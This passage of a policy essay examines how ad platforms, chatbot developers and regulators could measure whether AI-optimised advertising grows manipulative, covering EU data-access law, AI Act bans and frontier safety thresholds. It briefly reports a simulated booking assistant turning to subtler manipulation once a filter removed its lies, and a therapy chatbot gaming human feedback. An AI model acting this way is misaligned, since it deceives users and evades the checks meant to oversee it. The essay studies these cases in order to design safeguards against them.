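| Advertisers | Roughly, for their own ads | Repeat purchases only | Refunds and complaints only | No |
| Measurement firms | Roughly, across their clients | Repeat purchases only | No | No |
| Academics working with a platform | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees | If the platform agrees |
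| Independent researchers | No | Beliefs, but not their cause | Who sees which ads, but not the effect | Small tests only |
| Regulators | If they demand the data | If they demand the data | If they demand the data | If they demand the data |
| Employees | Whatever their job shows them | Whatever their job shows them | Whatever their job shows them | Whatever their job shows them |
| AI developers that sell ads | Yes, on their own services | Yes, if they survey users | Yes, including conversations | Yes |

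### Platforms

A platform's biggest advantage is that it keeps everyone's test results. Runge, Geinitz and Ejdemyr, in *Experimentation and Performance in Advertising*, mention that Facebook trained one of its prediction models on far more than 10,000 experiments. The papers on advertisers' holdout tests described earlier drew on 663 and 839 experiments. A platform also knows which ad it picked for each person and what that person did before and after.

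Meta can't see refunds or many purchases in shops unless advertisers report them. But AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* describes new settings that let advertisers send Meta their profit margins and "custom events", such as a customer's first purchase. Advertisers could presumably report refunds the same way, and Meta could then calculate refunds per extra sale.

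Platforms have a good reason to publish a large average lift, because it helps them sell ads. They have no such reason to publish a finding that ads work best on people who can't sleep, which would attract lawsuits and regulators. Even checking for this privately is risky, because documents leak. If no worrying internal finding ever comes out, that may only mean that the company never checked.

### Advertisers and the firms that measure for them

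Advertisers see orders, refunds and complaints, often more clearly than the platform does. But they don't know which of their ads each person saw, and they can't see other advertisers' results.

Few advertisers run the tests that would show what their ads do. Runge and colleagues, who all worked at Facebook, studied thousands of large companies that advertised there, mostly around 2019. These companies were big enough to have a Facebook representative who told them about the testing tools. Even so, at least 70% in every industry ran no holdout test of purchases in a year. In online retail, 22.2% ran at least one, and their tests covered 9.4% of their spending on Facebook ads. In the industry that tested least, 98.6% of 418 companies ran none. The share that test is presumably much lower among the millions of small advertisers.

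Companies also ignore other people's tests. In 2012 eBay paused its ads on searches for its own name and found that they had almost no effect on traffic, because without them, people clicked on the free link. It stopped buying the ads and saved more than $50 million a year. The BBC, *The Economist* and *Harvard Business Review* all covered the result.

In *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, Rao and Simonov (2018) used five years of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to see how other companies reacted. Among those in eBay's position, with no rival advertising on their name, only 11% stopped advertising on it. Companies didn't start experimenting more, either. Most had changed their advertising sharply enough to estimate its effect, but companies whose ads did little were just as likely to keep buying them as companies whose ads worked.

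Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers may not want to know the results of a test, because it can expose their past mistakes and shrink their budgets, while the benefit goes to the company as a whole.

The same incentive would affect what advertisers reveal about dangerous persuasion. A manager whose ads suddenly sold three times as much would probably give a conference talk about it, but would gain nothing by revealing that most of the extra buyers regretted their purchase. So advertisers' disclosures might be decent evidence of a jump in the size of effects but poor evidence of harm.

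According to Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), an experiment that might once have cost upwards of $100,000 can now cost $5,000, so many more companies will probably find out whether their ads have any effect. But at the mattress company's 30 cents per person reached, a $5,000 test would be too small to reliably detect a lift below about 26%, nearly three times the company's actual 9%. Small tests become informative when someone pools thousands of them, and only Google can do that.

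Advertisers may also be learning less from their campaigns. Rijo (2026), in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*, reports on a November column by Liz DeAngelis, an executive at the agency Brainlabs, about Meta's image generator, Muse Image. Advertisers traditionally change one part of an ad, such as the opening line, and use what they learn in the next ad. If Meta's software keeps altering ads during a campaign without reporting the changes, advertisers may see sales rise without learning why. DeAngelis still recommends trying the tool on a small part of a campaign. Her column contains no campaign data, and she says Muse Image hadn't yet been added to Meta's automated ad tools.

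Her argument is about wasted lessons, but it also matters for safety, because an advertiser can't object to a frightening ad it doesn't know about.

Meta is also making holdout tests look unnecessary. AdExchanger describes a setting called Incremental Attribution, which steers campaigns toward sales that the ads cause. Advertisers turn it on with one click and don't have to withhold ads from anybody, because Meta's software estimates the extra sales using data from thousands of past campaigns. Like other predictions trained on past campaigns, these estimates would be slow to reflect a sudden change in how persuasive ads are.

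Independent measurement firms offer a partial check. They often run tests that show ads in some cities and withhold them in others. These tests don't depend on the platform's records and can count sales in shops. A firm with hundreds of clients could publish a yearly average of its results, which would bring it some publicity. But city comparisons can't identify which person saw which message. These firms also work for advertisers, who wouldn't welcome a report on exploited customers, and several rely on data connections with Meta.

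### Academics, volunteers and employees

Academics who work with a platform can see almost any data it agrees to share, and most of the best evidence on ads comes from them. But the platform chooses the questions, often has employees as coauthors, and can limit the details that are published. Runge and colleagues named only one of the industries they studied, online retail, citing confidentiality. Better terms are possible, since Meta had no power to block the 2020 election study. But a researcher who publishes something embarrassing to the platform may not get data for the next project.

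Independent researchers can recruit volunteers who install software that records the ads they see, or who download their own data and donate it. A fairly small panel could show whether vulnerable people see manipulative ads more often than others do. Suppose 2,000 people join and 40 of them (2%) lie awake worrying about their health. If 20 of those 40 (50%) see a frightening mattress ad, but only 98 of the other 1,960 (5%) do, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

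The same panel couldn't show whether the ad made the worriers buy anything. Testing that would require withholding the ad from a random half of them, with about ten times as many worriers in each half. People who volunteer to have their phones monitored may also differ from other people.

Researchers have lost some of the sources that made it easier to follow what spread on social media. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later. Neither source would have shown the effects of ads.

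Independent researchers gain reputation by publishing alarming results, which is useful and also a reason to check their work carefully.

Employees who speak out risk their careers and sometimes a lawsuit, and they usually bring documents and memories rather than datasets. Their accounts are most valuable for showing investigators where to look. If a former engineer says that a dashboard sorts ad results by users' sleep patterns, for example, a regulator can request that dashboard.

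### AI developers that sell ads

Some companies that build chatbots now sell ads next to the answers. Qiu and Mei (2026) surveyed the companies' official documentation as of May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. OpenAI showed some users on its free and cheaper plans labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers, and stated that ads don't influence the answers. Microsoft used the whole conversation to choose ads in Copilot. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. No company had publicly documented selling a place inside the text of an answer.

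A chatbot developer would see more than Meta does from an ordinary ad, because people explain their problems to a chatbot in their own words. It can also test how persuasive its models are before releasing them.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the chance that the system recommends a product when someone has paid to affect the answer, minus the chance when nobody has. This is the same difference as p₁ − p₀, but for the chatbot's behavior instead of the customer's. A developer could measure it cheaply by running the same question 1,000 times with the commercial input and 1,000 times without it. If the model named a particular mattress in 300 answers with the input and 200 without it, the influence would be 10 percentage points.

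Outsiders can't run the second half of that experiment because they can't remove the commercial input. They would also struggle with the first half. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, point out that answers vary with the question's wording and by chance, so a bad answer may be difficult to reproduce.

Influence is hardest to observe when it never mentions a product. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, imagines a young woman who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview. The chatbot starts with her clothes because fashion retailers buy more ads than career counsellors do. The advice is reasonable, so she can't tell whether anyone paid for it.

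People use these assistants because they trust them, so developers have a lot to lose from a bad result. But a developer that really does keep ads out of its answers would gain by publishing the comparison. If several developers published theirs and one refused, the refusal would be mildly suspicious.

### What European law gives outsiders

The strongest legal routes to this data are in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits, publish an archive of ads, give researchers data and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

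Article 39 requires the ad archive to show each ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting choices and how many people it reached, and to keep the ad for a year after it was last shown. Unlike Meta's US library, the European archive therefore keeps the losing ads, so an auditor could check whether each advertiser's most widely shown ads use more fear than its least shown ones. This would be a rough measure of winner drift, because reach also depends on budget. The archive doesn't include purchases, holdout results, or which kinds of people the software chose.

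One of Article 40's two routes gives researchers data that are already public on the platform, such as posts. In its first year, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, researchers ran into inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data.

The other route, the most promising for this subject, lets "vetted" researchers request internal data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples, including individual histories of what people saw, data on ad targeting and prices, and the results of A/B tests of new features before launch. Advertisers' holdout tests aren't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, and researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out.

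A university could ask for Meta's pre-launch test results for an ad-writing tool, broken down by type of user. Its study would have to concern a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as serious harm to people's mental well-being or to minors. A project on whether mattress ads are getting more persuasive probably wouldn't qualify, while one on whether they exploit anxious people might. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, which rules out advertisers and measurement firms.

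In practice the route has been slow. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers describe applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which supervises TikTok, replied on 19 February 2026 that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the applicants' status, independence and data security, even though two team members had taken part in a pilot scheme. In May, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that nobody had yet received data. A Commission official told her that the process was improving.

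The Commission has begun to punish companies for obstruction. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the part of the decision about researchers. The decision also faulted X's ad archive. TikTok settled a case about ad transparency by promising changes, according to the Armenian news report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (mitk.am, 2026). Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* mentions a preliminary finding that Meta had also broken the rules on researchers' access.

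Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts total DSA fines at €870 million. Most of that has little to do with data access. The two largest fines were for shopping sites: €550 million for AliExpress, and €200 million for Temu over the risk of illegal products.

The Commission can also investigate for itself. On 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* refers to millions of deceptive ads and billions of impressions. Meta rejects the finding and says it has removed more than 159 million scam ads since last year. The investigation opened in April 2024, so the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding about lies that anyone could recognise, and it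 would take longer to reach one about subtler manipulation.

A November finding against TikTok comes closer to the third warning sign. According to mitk.am, the Commission concluded that the more people interact with videos, including potentially harmful ones about mental health or body image, the more such videos TikTok shows them. TikTok disputes this. The case concerns ordinary videos, but answering the same question about ads would amount to measuring a matching gap.

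In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot in the DSA's top tier. It has until about the end of the year to comply with its new duties, which include keeping an ad archive and giving vetted researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly EU users. It isn't obvious whether the archive must include ads shown in conversations where ChatGPT never searched the web.

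Companies also publish their risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these documents don't establish whether users are safe. Auditors do sometimes give negative ratings, though. One rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

### The United States and Britain

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 40. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can order a company to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect a crime. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The FTC could use the same kind of order to ask for holdout results by subgroup.

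The public would learn much less than the FTC, because the law forbids it to publish trade secrets. The public would also learn late. For example, the FTC sent large social media and video companies questions about their data practices in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

British researchers don't yet have a working scheme for getting data from companies. A 2025 law allows ministers to require companies to share data for research on online safety, and a publicly funded taskforce has been studying how access should work. Boutopoulou, who led the taskforce's report, argues that without better access nobody independent can check whether platforms' new protections for teenagers work. A scheme for online safety research might not cover ordinary commercial ads.

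| Legal route | State in late 2026 | Holdout results? | Outcomes for each message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ad archives | Running, uneven quality | No | No, only copies, dates and reach |
| EU access to public data | Running, with obstacles | No | No |
| EU vetted researchers | Open since October 2025; no data received by May 2026 | Possibly | Possibly |
| European Commission investigation | In use, slow | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it asks |
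| FTC orders | Available | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it asks |
| UK researcher access | Not yet working | No | No |

### The problem with flattering figures

Platforms already publish some evidence about persuasion because it helps them sell ads. Meta's return per ad dollar is one of the few figures that outsiders can follow from year to year, but Meta decides how to calculate it and whether to release it.

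The figure is still useful. Meta profits from exaggerating it, so slow growth in the published number is mildly reassuring. If the average ad had become twice as profitable for advertisers, Meta would surely have told them.

Selective reporting would make the series less useful than it looks. Suppose Meta could calculate the return in ten equally defensible ways, each with an independent random error of about 3%, and published the highest. The result would be about 4.6% too high on average. If Meta did this every time, the growth rate would still be right on average. But if it published a figure chosen without regard to the result one year and the highest of ten two years later, the series would show average growth of about 4.6% even if the true return had not changed. Meta has reported growth of 11% or 12% between editions.

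Meta also chooses to publish return per dollar, which rising ad prices can keep flat even as ads influence people more. Some flattering figures also combine gains from targeting with gains from persuasion, which a worried outsider would want to separate. Meta told AdExchanger that advertisers who tried Incremental Attribution got 46% more incremental conversions. That exceeds four years of growth in Meta's return per dollar, but the gain probably comes from targeting, because the setting changes how campaigns find buyers, not what the ads tell them. The advertisers who tried it may also differ from those who didn't.

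Meta's incentive to report large effects could also reverse once regulators start treating them as a danger. Meta would then have a reason to report small effects or to stop reporting. Its marketing figures would become least reliable when they mattered most, so the method and publication dates should be fixed while Meta still benefits from reporting large effects.

### The smallest useful disclosure

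Ten numbers a year from each large platform, each with a margin of error, would make all four signs visible:

| Warning sign | Numbers to publish | What the platform would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ads change each person more | Extra purchases per 10,000 people reached; average order; cost per person reached | Report more detail from a test like the one Meta already runs |
| Effects last or reach beliefs | Share of the effect left after six months; gap in beliefs between the ad-free group and everyone else | Keep counting purchases after the test ends; survey both groups |
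| Manipulation fitted to individuals | Largest effect in any group, with people grouped by the message the software would pick; refunds per extra sale | Record the software's choice for people in the held-out group; collect refund data |
| Messages improve faster than targeting | Persuasion gain; targeting gain; tailoring gain | Keep a frozen copy of the old delivery software and run the two-by-two experiment |

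The first row would cost almost nothing and has a built-in check. Together, the three numbers determine the return that the platform advertises, so a company that understated its effect on people to please regulators would also have to understate advertisers' returns.

The other rows need new work, and the last is the most expensive. An independent auditor should verify all ten numbers. This verification could become part of the audits the DSA already requires.

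Chatbots need additional measures because a conversation has no fixed message to archive. Barcay wants companies to disclose which signals they optimize their systems for. A developer could state in one sentence whether it trains on clicks, purchases or time spent. Wu and Bao go further and propose recording which sources, sponsored or not, contributed to each part of an answer. Comparing answers with and without commercial input would be easier to set up and probably more informative.

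### Privacy and trade secrets

Averages over millions of people don't threaten anyone's privacy. Measuring harm to a small group without threatening privacy is harder, because the platform has to work out who belongs to the group. A list of anxious people is what alarmed the public about Facebook's analysis of teenagers' moods. Grouping people by the message the software would pick for them doesn't entirely solve this, because a list of the people it would frighten is in effect a list of anxious people.

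But an optimizer that exploits them has, in effect, already made that list. The safest arrangement is for the platform to do the calculation inside its own systems and publish only the result. Vetted researchers could check it in a secure environment that doesn't let them take the data away. The Commission's regulation allows regulators to require such an environment.

Companies will also argue that these numbers are trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusing a vetted researcher access, though they can justify stricter conditions. Courts haven't been very sympathetic to similar complaints about ad archives. Amazon won a temporary reprieve from publishing its ad data, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it, and Peers reports that requests from Pornhub and XVideos also failed.

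A platform could also keep its ads' actual effect private by setting the first year's figure at 100 and publishing only the changes. Competitors would learn that ads had become 8% more effective, for example, but not how effective they were. For the first warning sign, the growth rate matters more than the level. But readers couldn't compare the published figures with the advertised return, so an auditor would have to see the real numbers.

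There is a stronger case against publishing results for individual messages, because a public table showing which ads work best on lonely or frightened people would teach fraudsters how to target them. Regulators and vetted researchers should see those results, and the public should see only the size of the largest effect and the kind of product involved.

The most serious difficulty is that a company that must publish a number may prefer not to calculate it, just as a marketing manager may prefer not to test the ads. A disclosure rule that covered only existing results would reward companies for not testing, so the rule would have to require the tests as well. Cost is a poor excuse for skipping the basic test, since the 2022 test withheld ads from only 0.5% of each campaign's audience for one week.

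## What regulators and AI developers already treat as a trigger

Google and the European Union both have rules about when AI becomes too manipulative, and OpenAI used to have one. These rules mostly depend on what a propagandist could do with a model, or on whether an AI system has seriously harmed somebody. None of them uses lift, refunds or any other commercial result as a trigger, so an ad optimizer could probably show all four warning signs without triggering any of the rules.

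### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model now reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and Google reasonably expects this to cause severe harm that wouldn't happen without generative AI.

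This definition contains no numbers. Google doesn't specify how many people, how big a change or which contexts, and it labels the threshold exploratory.

Google tests for the capability with experiments on people. According to Google DeepMind (2026), researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the person to a version without AI, an AI with explicit instructions to steer people, or an AI without explicit instructions to do so. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and observe what the person does. Like a holdout test, this design lets researchers estimate what people would have done without the AI.

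A threshold has to measure the effect on people, because in the 10,101-person study mentioned earlier, the number of manipulative messages was a poor guide to how well they worked. Google's framework includes no test results.

The threshold would be hard to apply to advertising even if Google made it precise. It covers misuse by "threat actors", which doesn't include a mattress company whose software drifts into frightening people. It also covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, not the software that ranks ads. Google has a lower warning tier for chemical and biological weapons and for models that might escape human control, but none for manipulation.

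Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, partly because manipulation would cause harm slowly and society could defend itself. This is reasonable, but society can respond in time only if somebody is measuring the harm.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's original safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the old critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could produce content that gets almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Ads are far below this level, since the median campaign in the 2019–20 experiments changed the behavior of about 2 people in 10,000.

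In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three categories and left persuasion out. OpenAI said the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't meet it. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem, but he doesn't think that excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He reports that OpenAI's own o3 model rated the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its other policies.

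OpenAI is right that harm from persuasion is usually spread across many people and hard to trace to one model. But a dangerous ad system would also cause harm this way, through many bad purchases, so a definition of severe harm that requires a single catastrophe would not cover it.

Another change in the same update matters at least as much for advertising. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, those given extra training for a particular purpose. In the 2025 study of political persuasion by chatbots, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Testing only the original model would miss such an increase, and a company that trains a model on its sales is doing this kind of fine-tuning.

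Mowshowitz also wrote that similar frameworks at other labs did not cover persuasion, so Anthropic's presumably did not in April 2025. Anthropic's most relevant commitment is to keep Claude free of ads. That removes the advertising incentive to manipulate users, but an AI company can also profit from keeping subscribers dependent on its chatbot.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law, gives models from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They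 estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and if it isn't, add safeguards until it is.

A developer that follows the code has to assess manipulation even if its own framework doesn't cover it. But the developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Officials and companies are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies that signed the code discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation at their third meeting with the European Commission. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed how information about models in real use could supplement tests done before release. Results from sales chatbots would be information of this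 kind, and this discussion is the closest any of these bodies has come to asking for them.

### What Article 5 bans

The AI Act also bans some practices outright. For manipulation, the guidelines of the European Commission list four conditions, and a system breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

- Somebody puts the AI system on the market or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
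- The techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only to cases that involve distorted behaviour and significant harm. Fines for breaching either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

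Neither ban requires anyone to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them, and cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues. Another example is a system that learns to game human feedback, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. The ban wouldn't apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate precautions.

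The guidelines generally permit ordinary advertising. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes them as describing personalized ads as "not inherently manipulative", provided the ads don't use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a system may appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. The Commission's example of an illegal campaign uses software to target desperate people in poor neighbourhoods with ads for predatory financial products.

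The mattress ad that frightens people who can't sleep would probably be legal under these bans. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't apply, because sleeplessness isn't a matter of age or economic situation and usually isn't a disability. The Commission excludes loneliness from that ban on similar grounds, though it notes that the manipulation ban might cover it. But the manipulation ban requires significant harm, which is hard to show if the buyer can return the mattress after 100 nights.

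The online casino is a better fit. Gambling losses can ruin people, and the Commission suggests that being deep in debt may count as an economic vulnerability.

Consumer law has a lower bar, so it could catch a misleading countdown clock on a discount. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a practice need only be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when software writes a message for one person.

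### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but there has been little enforcement to learn from. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) expected fines to become enforceable in August 2025. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of the enforcement rules. When the Commission published it in May 2026, member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities, despite an August 2025 deadline.

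That report was the Commission's first review of whether the list of bans needed changing. The Commission had no cases to study, so it relied on databases of AI incidents and on consultations, including 547 responses from the public, companies and other organizations. The main database had recorded 3,791 incidents in 17 months, mostly from news coverage. The Commission concluded that the bans already cover the worst cases of addictive design and of interfaces that trick people, and said it would keep monitoring them.

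A campaign that exploited worriers while producing an ordinary 6% lift would never make the news, so it wouldn't be in the database. Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, but a worrier who sees a frightening ad can't tell that other people saw a plain one.

### If regulators used commercial results

Lift would fit well into Article 5 because the legal question is whether people made a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and a holdout test measures that.

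In the frightening mattress campaign, 10,600 people out of a million buy, and 600 of them wouldn't have bought without the ad. For a buyer picked at random, the chance that the ad caused the purchase is about 6%. Among the 20,000 worriers, 800 buy, including those 600, so the chance is 75%. A regulator with the subgroup result could say that the ad probably caused a given worrier's purchase, but could say very little about any particular buyer from the average alone.

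Someone would still have to read the ad to decide whether it impaired anyone's judgement, and refunds per extra sale would help in assessing harm.

Commercial evidence would also make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. The Commission considers whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. If a company's own test shows that an ad affects worriers 50 times as much as the average person, the company can hardly argue that harm to them was unforeseeable.

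This gives companies another reason not to run the test, so regulators would have to require the test or give companies credit for running it and acting on the result. The Commission's guidelines already mention prior testing as a way to reduce possible harm.

AI developers would benefit too, because sales tests can be much larger than laboratory studies. The trial of the sales chatbot Javo had 14.8 million visitors, more than a thousand times as many as the 10,101-person study. Google helps advertisers run holdout tests, so it could compare its models' effects on sales with its laboratory results if it assigned the models to customers at random.

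### How many alarms would be false

Any trigger will sometimes go off for harmless systems. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of ad systems are dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the sign would appear in 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, so a system that shows it would have a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%.

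If the signs are independent, each one that appears multiplies the odds of danger by 4 (80% ÷ 20%), and each one that is absent divides them by 4:

| Signs that appear | Dangerous systems | Harmless systems | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 checked | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 2 of 2 checked | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| 3 of 3 checked | 26 | 8 | 77% |
| 4 of 4 checked | 20 | 2 | 93% |
| 2 of 4 checked | 8 | 146 | 5% |

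In the last row, a regulator checks four signs and finds two. The two missing signs cancel out the two that appeared, so the chance of danger is the same as before the check. A regulator who remembers the 46% might raise the alarm anyway, so anyone who reports warning signs should also report which ones they looked for and didn't find.

Waiting for all four signs would make false alarms very rare, but it would miss 30 of the 50 dangerous systems.

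The answer also depends on the starting probability. After seeing two signs out of two, someone who began at 1% would end up at 14%, and someone who began at 20% would end up at 80%. So people who disagree about how dangerous these systems are will probably still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

### The signs aren't independent

All four signs rely on the same platform's records, so a second sign is less informative than the table suggests. If Meta got better at recording purchases, the measured effect per person would rise. The effect remaining after six months might rise too, because Meta would also record more of the later purchases. The largest subgroup effect would rise as well if Meta had been missing some of the worriers' purchases. Three warning signs could then appear without any increase in persuasiveness.

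If the people in the held-out group buy unusually few mattresses one year by chance, every measure that uses that group as its baseline will look worse. Some of the signs also overlap by definition, since better messages increase the effect per person unless something else reduces it.

In the example, 190 harmless systems show the first sign. If the second sign were independent of the first, 38 of them would show it too, and the chance of danger after both signs would be 46%. If a shared cause made half of them show the second sign, the number would be 95 and the chance would be 25%. If 80% of them showed it, the chance would stay at 17%, so the second sign would add nothing.

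The same problem affects good news. A platform that hides or miscounts purchases could make all four signs disappear together.

Two warning signs from different sources are stronger evidence than four from one platform. A regulator could compare Meta's holdout results with city-level tests by a measurement firm, refund records from banks, and ads recorded by a panel of volunteers. A change in Meta's tracking wouldn't affect the last three.

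### How a company could beat a published threshold

Suppose a regulator announced that it would investigate any ad that made at least 1 person in 100 in any group buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. The frightening ad affects 3 in 100 worriers, so it should trigger an investigation. A company could avoid one without making the ad any less harmful:

- **Blur the groups.** If the company reports on a category in which nine tenths of the people aren't worriers, the effect falls to 0.3 in 100.
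- **Split the influence.** Four ads that each affect 0.75 in 100 worriers would all pass, though together they could do as much as the original.
- **Pick the week.** The company could run the test when it expects the ad to do badly.
- **Move the threshold.** Google's framework lets the company reset the alert that precedes its threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous and the risk is acceptable. That is sensible after a false alarm, but a company under commercial pressure could easily misuse it.
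- **Point at competitors.** Google may also count a release as low-risk if other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If every company reasoned like this, each could use the others to justify releasing a more manipulative model.

The EU's AI Office is worried about a version of this last problem. At the July 2026 meeting, it told companies not to loosen their safety rules in response to competitors except in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

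An optimizer could also get around the threshold without anyone planning it, much as the simulated booking assistant turned to subtler manipulation once a filter removed its lies. So the ad system's developers shouldn't train it on the warning signs.

Keeping some details secret would help. A regulator could publish the threshold and the method, but let an auditor choose the groups and the test weeks, and add up the effects of all the ads a person sees from one advertiser. Companies might object that they can't obey a rule they can't see, which would be a strong objection if failing the test led straight to a fine, but is much weaker if it leads only to another test.

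### Measure first, limit later

The proof a regulator needs before acting should depend on the cost of the action. Suppose a dangerous ad system would do $100 million of harm, another round of testing costs $1 million, and suspending the system costs $50 million. When one warning sign appears, the chance of danger is 17% and the expected harm is $17 million, which justifies another test but not a suspension. With two independent signs, the expected harm is $46 million, almost enough to justify suspension.

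A graded response could have four stages:

| Stage | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | None | The platform publishes its figures every year and an auditor checks them |
| Second look | One sign appears | The auditor repeats the test on new people and looks for the same change in another source |
| Freeze | The sign appears again, or another appears in independent data | The platform stops updating the software for the affected products while the auditor reads the ads |
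| Limits | The auditor finds manipulation and harm | The platform stops using that software for those products or people, and the regulator considers fines |

Repeating the test removes most false alarms caused by chance, because a lucky result is unlikely to happen twice. A repeat on the same platform wouldn't catch a change in tracking, so the auditor also needs another source.

Freezing the software is much cheaper than switching it off, because the ads keep running and only the learning stops. It also preserves the copy of the old system that the two-by-two experiment needs.

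Some limits cost little enough to impose early. If the sign is a large effect on likely compulsive gamblers, withholding casino ads from a few thousand people costs the platform very little and could prevent losses that nobody will refund. A regulator could reasonably require this at 17%, without waiting for the second test.

Companies could use the extra testing to delay. The Commission's investigation of scam ads on Meta took more than two and a half years to produce a preliminary finding, and a system that keeps learning could change a lot in that time. Each stage therefore needs a deadline. If the platform didn't supply the data for a second test within, say, 90 days, the regulator would freeze the software as if the warning sign had appeared again.
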